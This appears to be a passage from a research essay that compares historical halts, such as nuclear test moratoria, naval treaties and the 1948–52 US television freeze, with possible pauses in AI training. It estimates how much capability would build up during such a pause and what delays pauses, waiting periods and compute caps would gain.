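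On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons program, set off a conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

### Simulation in place of tests

The American halt to nuclear testing that began in 1992 was also meant to be temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) says that the law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested, which lifted the legal ban, but every president has kept the moratorium. The halt was expected to last a few years and has so far lasted 34, as Heninger's argument about temporary bans would suggest.

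The weapons program continued, and since 1993 the laboratories have maintained the arsenal through computer simulation and laboratory work. They also conduct subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had conducted 34 of these by May 2024 and plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The NNSA requested $4.57 billion for 2027 for the research program that includes this work, 38 percent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The agency is also modernizing seven types of warhead.

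Modern simulation is a better substitute for testing than the calculations that misled Los Alamos about the W52, partly because it draws on data from more than a thousand tests. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that Brandon Williams, who now heads the NNSA, agreed at his confirmation hearing that Cold War tests had supplied the scientific basis for checking the arsenal since 1992. The GAO, Congress's auditor, writes that the moratorium depends on a continuing assessment that the country does not need explosive tests to keep its weapons safe and effective.

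Research during a long halt can therefore reduce the pressure to resume testing. If designers can learn from simulations what they used to learn from tests, they will have fewer tests to run when the halt ends. But simulation could also let them develop weapons unlike any they have tested, and some analysts fear that such designs will lead to demands for new tests. The research would then have built up latent capability that only a test could confirm. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this capability exists, because the United States has not resumed testing.

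If the United States resumed nuclear testing, its rivals would probably benefit more than it would. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that new tests would let Russia and China catch up, because the United States has tested far more often and has much better computational tools. The Arms Control Association counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet and 45 Chinese. The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed with Hecker, and Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

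Hecker argues that the halt in nuclear testing has preserved an American lead, and that ending it would release progress mainly in the countries that are behind. His argument is stronger as long as simulation works well for the United States, because each new test then adds less to American knowledge. A former official of the first Trump administration took the opposite position in 2024, writing that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined.

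### Readiness to test in late 2026

The official American goal is to be able to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, the Congressional Research Service reports. President Clinton set that goal in 1993. Under a 2022 policy, the country is expected to be able to explode a stockpiled weapon within 36 months, with limited instruments to measure the result. The National Academies of Sciences found in 2012 that complying with safety and environmental rules would take longer than restoring equipment. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. Some years ago Drew Walter, a Pentagon official, said that a test with minimal measurements would take only months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*.

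In 1961 the United States conducted an underground nuclear test about two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. American scientists now know far more about their weapons than they did then, but they would need much longer than two weeks to test one. The National Nuclear Security Administration has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. It maintains testing skills through subcritical experiments and other programs, much as the nuclear rocket and test detection projects kept crews together in Nevada during the first moratorium.

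In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said that the tests would not include nuclear explosions, the Associated Press (2025) reported. In May 2026 Wright said that the country did not need explosive tests but that the president could still choose to hold them, according to Salem (2026).

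Russia claims to be readier. After Trump's announcement, Putin asked officials for proposals on possible tests. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov advised starting preparations immediately and said that the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya was ready for tests at short notice, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Belousov had an obvious reason to sound ready, and he gave no specific timeline. The Kremlin set no deadline for the proposals, according to FBC News. Two aircraft arrived on Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, but they track missiles in flight, and The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) described them as a sign of a missile test. On 15 November Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that countries should keep to their voluntary moratoria and that Russia would respond if others tested, according to RT's *Ульянов*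 (2026).

The United States doubts that Russia and China have fully stopped nuclear testing. It has said since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments with a small nuclear yield. In testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee in April 2026, the head of the NNSA cited State Department reporting that China had carried out explosive tests and tried to hide them. Both countries deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). If the accusations are true, Russia and China have kept learning from small explosions while the United States has not. They would have fewer questions left to settle in a burst of open tests than a country that had fully stopped.

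### Warships between the wars

The naval treaties that began in Washington in 1922 almost stopped the main naval powers from building battleships, and limited the size and guns of the few they did build. Until the treaties lapsed in 1936, navies put their effort into what the rules still allowed. The United States got better performance from ships within the weight limits, and Britain used a loophole, but Italy understated how much its ships weighed. Aircraft improved greatly, with stronger engines, better aerodynamics and new ways of attacking ships.

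A reader of Heninger's survey proposed the halt on battleships as its missing example of overhang. The US Navy had eight aircraft carriers when the Second World War began. During the war it gained 141 more, most of them small, but only ten battleships. The halt on battleships had ended, but the largest increase was in carriers, which had become far more useful because their main input, aircraft, had kept improving.

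Heninger then looked up the total tonnage of the great powers' navies. The American total rose almost sixfold from 1940 to 1945. The data seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other powers. A writer on naval history persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with support ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. No available dataset was accurate even to within a factor of two.

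Even with better data, it would be hard to separate the treaties' effect from the war's, because the war began soon after the treaties ended. The United States would have built a large fleet to fight Japan whether or not it had limited its battleships in the 1920s, and it would have built far fewer carriers without the war. The naval case is good evidence that progress can continue in inputs that a treaty does not cover, but we can't use it to determine how much of the later burst came from the treaties.

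Germany's return to submarines is easier to interpret. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines after the First World War, but German designers kept in practice through a company in the Netherlands that worked on submarines for other countries. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again. The German navy put its first new one into service less than two weeks later, so it must have started building before the agreement. This was latent capability in the strict sense, because Germany had designs, parts and trained people ready in advance.

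### Which halts ended in a burst

Improving inputs do not seem to be enough to cause a burst. The Soviet laboratories kept working during every pause, but only the first pause ended with far more tests than before. Demand at the end of the halt seems to matter at least as much. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted to test new designs and frighten its opponents, and in the 1940s the United States was fighting a war. In 1987 and 1990, however, the Soviet leadership was trying to stop testing altogether. The rules that apply after a halt also matter, as the slow restart of 1964 shows.

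Commercial demand can have the same effect as a military crisis. From 1948 to 1952, the US government stopped issuing licenses for new television stations while it decided how to divide up the airwaves. During the freeze, families kept buying television sets and companies kept applying for licenses. The number of stations more than tripled within two years after the freeze ended. This growth would not appear on a graph of technical performance, because the quality of television did not suddenly improve.

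Whether a burst counts as catch-up can depend on the trend it is compared with. The world's nuclear powers carried out 18 tests in 1953, 55 in 1957 and 178 in 1962. The 1962 total is far above the average for the 1950s. But if tests had kept growing at the 1953 to 1957 rate, there would have been about 220 in 1962 without any moratorium. By that measure, the burst brought testing closer to its earlier trend but still left it below. Five years is a long time to extend a trend of rapid growth, so neither comparison is clearly right.

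These halts are also a poor sample. Most involve one activity, and four of the pauses in testing took place in one country. Some halts have never ended, so any latent capability they have built up remains unknown. People are also more likely to remember and study a halt that was followed by a burst than one that ended quietly.

Governments may also agree to halts more readily when they need the activity less. American nuclear tests had fallen from 18 in 1984 to 6 in 1992 before the current moratorium, and French tests from 12 in 1981 to 6 in 1991. Such halts would leave little to release even if researchers kept working. But in 1958 the number of tests worldwide had more than doubled in a year, partly because the nuclear powers were rushing to finish before the halt. Television was also growing fast when the freeze began. Both of these halts ended in a burst of activity, and they are the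 closest precedents for halting something growing as quickly as AI training.

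## Which inputs to AI would keep growing during a training pause

If a rule stopped only large training runs, companies could still expand every input to AI by buying chips, building data centers, running small experiments, collecting data and hiring people. How much latent capability they would build up depends on how fast each input is growing now and whether companies would still want more of it without new models to train.

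### The stock of chips

AI chips sold just before a training pause would start working during it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, had been sold by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were probably running, because chips take a quarter or two to install. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the world's stock of AI chips from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

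Growth has since slowed slightly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

The frontier companies use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the working total at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. A company that resumed training could therefore rent chips that other businesses had been using, and its compute could grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's compute has already been doing so, growing about fourfold a year, but that can't continue for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a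 fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

### Whether companies would buy chips only to run existing models

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second if they all ran the same large open model, depending on how much text the model has to read first. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. The paper bases its estimate on the time the chips need for arithmetic and for moving data in and out of memory, corrected using 111 real test runs.

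Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by how many tokens Google and the wider industry process. At those rates, demand would triple each year relative to capacity. The researchers call the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that process these tokens. But rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which also suggests a shortage.

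That demand would probably grow more slowly during a pause, because people use more tokens when a better model can do work that the last one could not. Companies also keep finding ways to serve more customers with the same chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If growth in demand fell from tenfold to below 4.6-fold, the shortage would start to ease.

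Investors already doubt that running models will pay for all the planned chips. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses and want companies to spend less on training and more on serving customers. But they see no guarantee that this would work as a business, since many customers are switching to cheaper models.

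Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, the stock of chips would keep growing. Suppose the stock has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI. If no chips wear out, the stock would grow 2.8-fold over a two-year pause, compared with 6.8-fold at the current rate. Little hardware would accumulate during a short pause only if chip purchases fell sharply.

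### Data center construction

The chips for one training run have to exchange data constantly, so the size of the largest single site matters as well as the total stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest site's power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

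In August 2024 the largest AI data center had the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. By the end of May 2026 the largest had the equivalent of 760,000, and Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site in January 2028. That would be almost a fivefold increase in 19 months, a little slower than the recent trend, though companies may announce larger sites.

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a company could start and finish one during a two-year pause. A ban on large training runs would not prevent this, but local opposition might. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and that by one estimate 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause in construction.

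### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability, compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

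The price of AI is falling even faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure includes cheaper chips and better ways of running models, so it doesn't measure improvements in training methods alone. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

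Matching a level that someone else has reached may be easier than going beyond it. The December 2025 forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher rate for this catch-up progress, but its data leave out private models whose training compute is unknown. If the estimate is even roughly right, smaller companies could match a paused leader using training runs too small for the ban to cover.

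### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, could predict unseen text from the company's own code after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

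One explanation is that OpenAI released an overhang of its own. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that the company had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply all of that research at once, on a much larger stock of chips. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

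The fitted lines give a rough test of this idea. From late 2022 to late 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.05 a year on average. If it would have fallen that fast without the scaling problems, the whole acceleration could be catch-up. If it would have fallen more slowly, something else must have contributed, such as AI systems doing more of the research. OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Still, this is probably the closest AI has come to a halt in one kind of large training run while other research continued, and faster progress followed.

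Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

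A surplus of hardware for single training runs already exists, whereas in 2023 Nora Belrose and others worried mainly that hardware would pile up during a pause. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, the largest site in May 2026 could carry out about 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That is 26 times the 10^26 operations that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. Companies could train much larger models without waiting for more chips, but they also need those chips for customers and experiments. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to serving customers nor to training runs, which suggests that experiments took most of it.

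Algorithms also now account for most of the growth in effective compute. If hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, algorithms contribute about 65 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. During a pause that froze algorithms but not chips, latent capability would build up at only about a third of the normal rate of progress.

The definition of a large training run therefore matters more. A ban on runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of 2026's Claude models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that laws on large AI developers cover models trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

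### Whether algorithms would improve without large runs

Some methods help much more in large models than in small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might make a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

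This affects how researchers measure progress. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. When the company tries the new methods at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the gain appeared because the run was larger. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. He asks them to publish data that would show how large it is.

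If a pause limited the size of training runs, algorithms would seem to improve more slowly, but some of the improvement would only be delayed. A method that barely seemed to help in small runs could help a lot in the first large run after the pause, so even the company that held it would not know the full size of its algorithmic overhang.

Small experiments can still produce a lot of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

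That is far below the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, and the difference could mean that most progress depends on scale. But Patel and Han left out the companies' secret methods and everything that happens after pretraining. Their largest runs were also ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so we can learn little from them about a pause that allowed runs of 10^24 or 10^25.

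Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and engineers have to find out why. Some of these problems appear only at the next scale, so companies would not discover them until a pause ended, which would spread the jump in capability over a longer time. If gw is right about OpenAI's trouble with pretraining, such problems can take two years to solve.

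Small experiments also need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. On this view, rules that restrict research compute would be especially effective.

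The company in Larsen and Dean's example cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 64 to 19 percent. Under the formula, its software progress would fall to 58 percent of the old speed if its labor stayed the same. If AI agents did all the research and their chips counted toward the same limit, labor would fall too, and progress would drop to 30 percent.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. The formula gives a similar figure, 1.8 times, for the same difference in research compute. The estimates are only a loose check on each other, because neither comes from an experiment in which a company lost most of its research compute.

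### Data and training environments

If the results of Patel and Han also hold for larger models, data may be one of the most important inputs to build up during a pause. Their 12-fold gain works out to about 1.5-fold a year. In 2019 a public collection of training text had about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained separate models to pick out the text that improved performance most. A ban on large training runs would allow all of this work. Much of it is training small models on different data and comparing the results, which AI agents could probably do.

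These gains may not carry over fully. Patel and Han think careful selection matters less for large models, which can learn from a huge amount of mixed material. People also can't write another internet's worth of text during a two-year pause, so companies would have to rely more on text written by AI. The experiments did not test how well that works.

Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to grade the results, such as programming problems with automatic tests. Companies build many of these privately, so their growth is hard to measure. Engineers could keep making them during a pause and use existing models to check that the tasks work. A company with two years' worth of unused environments could improve its models quickly once the pause ended. If the ban covered only pretraining, the company could use the environments without waiting.

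### Money and staff

Spending on AI infrastructure grows more steadily than the other inputs. The largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter this spending would exceed the cash their businesses generate, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing and investors.

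Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Heninger thinks a ban can drive away investors, and a training pause could drive away some of those who fund this growth. Even without a pause, MacCarthy and Klaus report, the valuation Anthropic sought for its stock market listing fell from $2 trillion to between $1.3 and $1.5 trillion.

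The number of researchers is becoming a poorer guide to how much research a company can do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly a company can add research labor without hiring anyone. A ban on large training runs would free some chips to run more agents, though the agents would improve little unless companies could train better ones with smaller runs.

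### A two-year pause under three rules

The stored-jump model can turn these rates into an example. Suppose all training above a certain size stops for two years, and that the limit is low enough to prevent any frontier model. The example makes these further assumptions:

- Hardware normally grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so effective compute normally grows about 16-fold a year.
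- Companies give the same share of their chips to the largest training run after the pause as before it.
- If only large runs stop, chip growth continues at the full rate and algorithms improve at 75 percent of their old rate on the logarithmic scale. This is roughly the difference between 2.5 and 3.3 in Davidson's invented example.
- If research compute stops too, algorithms improve at 20 percent of their old rate. In Greenblatt's formula, this is what would happen if about 3 percent of research compute stayed in use, for example because engineers kept making existing models cheaper to run.
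- If chip growth stops too, the stock of chips stays constant, and it returns to its normal growth as soon as the pause ends.
- Companies take one year to use up the stored jump.

| What the rule stops | Stored jump | Growth in the year after the pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs only | 99-fold | About 1,550-fold | 4 months |
| Large runs and research compute | 14-fold | About 220-fold | 12.5 months |
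| Large runs, research compute and chip growth | 2-fold | About 32-fold | 21 months |

Under the weakest rule, a two-year pause delays AI by only four months, and effective compute grows a hundred times as much as normal in the year after the pause. Stopping research compute makes this jump about seven times smaller, and stopping chip growth makes it about seven times smaller again. Even under the strictest rule, effective compute grows twice as much as normal in that year.

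The first row depends most on the assumptions about algorithms. If AI agents made algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast during the pause as before it, the stored jump would be nearly 1,500-fold, and AI would end up about eight months ahead of its old trend. But agents would also speed up research without a pause, so much of that lead would disappear if AI were compared with where it would have been without one. If spending on chips stayed flat instead, the jump would be about 42-fold and AI would be delayed by about eight months.

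The second assumption may also be wrong. Companies already own enough hardware for runs far larger than those behind most of the year's Claude models. After a pause, they could give a larger share of it to training, especially if they feared a rival would do so first. That would add to the jump, although the extra hardware would not have come from the pause. But if they ran into new problems at larger scales, they would need more than a year to use up what they had stored.

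## What models and real delays show about AI slowdowns

The two-year example above assumes that algorithmic progress continues at a fixed speed during the pause. But that speed depends partly on how good AI systems are at research, so slowing AI down also slows the research that improves it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to account for this. The group has used later versions of the model to estimate how much time several slowdown measures would gain, including two that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026.

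### How the AI Futures Model works

In the model, a company's main inputs are computing power and human labor, which it uses to run experiments that lead to more efficient software. This raises effective compute, so AI systems get better at research and the next round of experiments is more productive.

AI speeds up this work in two ways. It writes code, so the company can set up experiments faster. It also develops research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from results, so the company gets more from each experiment. Faster coding helps less over time because the company runs short of chips for its experiments, but better research taste keeps helping.

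The model predicts when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder could replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's research taste, so it can fully automate AI research. Next is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. The last is superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

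Each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more research. If research taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. If it doesn't, the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more compute. The simulations include both outcomes.

The mathematics is easier to follow in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa reduces the model to its main parts. Let S be the efficiency of software, C compute, L human labor and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

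growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β.

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labor on each remaining task. The share of tasks automated, f, rises as effective compute, C × S, grows. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute matter, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range. If f, the share of tasks AI does, rises from 50 to 99 percent, there is 50 times as much labor for each remaining task, but research speeds up only about 2.2-fold because the company has no more chips than before.

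### The estimated delays

Lifland published most of the AI Futures Project's estimates the day after Amodei's November essay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model for waiting periods, which are rules that prohibit a company from using a new model for AI research until a set time after training it.

| Measure | Delay | Until | Estimate by |
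|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
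| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. His estimate for the 60- to 90-day period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule covering only major new models would probably gain less time. Larsen and Dean call their figure rough.

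### Why a late training run costs so little

In the model, Anthropic recovers about 94 percent of a six-week delay. Its researchers keep running experiments while the training run waits, and its existing models keep helping them. When the run starts, the company can use everything it has learned in the meantime. It loses only the extra help the new model would have given its researchers had it been ready sooner. In the stored-jump model, J/g is almost as large as P.

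Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. One likely reason is that models of this kind multiply training compute by current software efficiency. In these models, a new method improves the best AI as soon as someone discovers it, whereas a real company first has to train an AI with it.

A longer limit on pretraining would have some of the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to go beyond certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can better understand and monitor AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would help, but less than other proposals. For example, companies could game the measure or turn to reinforcement learning,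 which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems.

### Why waiting periods and compute caps cost more

A waiting period slows every generation of AI, because each one has to do its research with older models. A simple calculation shows how the delay adds up. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the capability of the AI doing it, and that capability doubles every 60 days without a rule. With a waiting period of τ days, capability grows at a daily rate λ, where

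λ = k × e^(−λτ) and k = ln 2 / 60.

A 60-day wait stretches each doubling from 60 days to about 94, so AI is 168 days behind after five doublings. With a 14-day wait, each doubling takes 69 days, and the delay after five doublings is 45 days. Gould and Bostock's much more detailed simulation shows the same pattern, with a total delay of two to three times the waiting period.

They still consider four months a small gain, since Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Researchers lose little because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But a waiting period also stores up little capability. If the rule suddenly ended, a company with a 60-day wait would gain the use of only the models from the past 60 days.

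A compute cap limits how many experiments a company can run. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute and kept the same labor, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would run at 52 percent of its old speed. A year's work would take almost two years, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay.

That estimate doesn't cover what happens when the cap ends and the company can again use all its chips for research. If compute grows 2.6-fold during the year gained, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the explosion would be about twice as fast as one that started a year earlier, so one that would have lasted a year would last about six months. Using the same ratio, Forethought calculates that if the proposed US–China deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times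 faster.

So a cap could gain a year before the most dangerous period and lose six months during it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that a pause that ends before the critical period begins may add no time to that period, or may even shorten it. A cap that stayed in force throughout the explosion would avoid this, but the AI Futures Project finds that even then a constant cap gains most of its time at relatively low levels of capability, while a waiting period has more effect at higher levels.

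### How much to trust these numbers

The model's creators say they based only some of its settings on data and guessed the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, trusts its predictions of takeoff speed less than its predictions of when takeoff will start, and the delay estimates depend heavily on takeoff speed. The 2025 version also left out AI's effect on chip design and production, which could make takeoff faster, and did not treat a shortage of training data separately.

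Kwa's main criticism is that the model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in the simpler version. One of the 33 describes whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) agreed that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses". They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate from that.

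The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all thought that this would probably happen in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

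The forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as their AI 2027 scenario had predicted, and they later revised this to about 75 percent.

Waiting periods have different effects in other models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the rate at which the length of tasks AI can complete grows. The model doesn't include AI labor, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. A waiting period would therefore cause no delay, while a limit on chip growth would slow progress for as long as it lasted.

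In Kwa's model, a waiting period would slow research only slightly at first. With middle parameter values and progress at its early-2026 speed, a 60-day wait slows research by about 1 percent at the level of automation Kwa assumes for that time, and by about 3 percent when AI can do nearly all the tasks. The slowdown would grow as progress sped up, because a 60-day-old model would be further behind the newest one. But Kwa doesn't expect 99 percent automation until 2032, and the model does not treat research taste as a separate skill that could drive explosive progress.

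In all three models, software progress continues between large training runs. The conclusion that one late run delays progress only a little is therefore more reliable than the exact estimate of 2 to 3 days. The figures for waiting periods are much less certain, because they depend on how much of the research AI will do and how quickly it improves.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

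EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to pretraining, not to the company's other research. Customers can still use the existing models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment.

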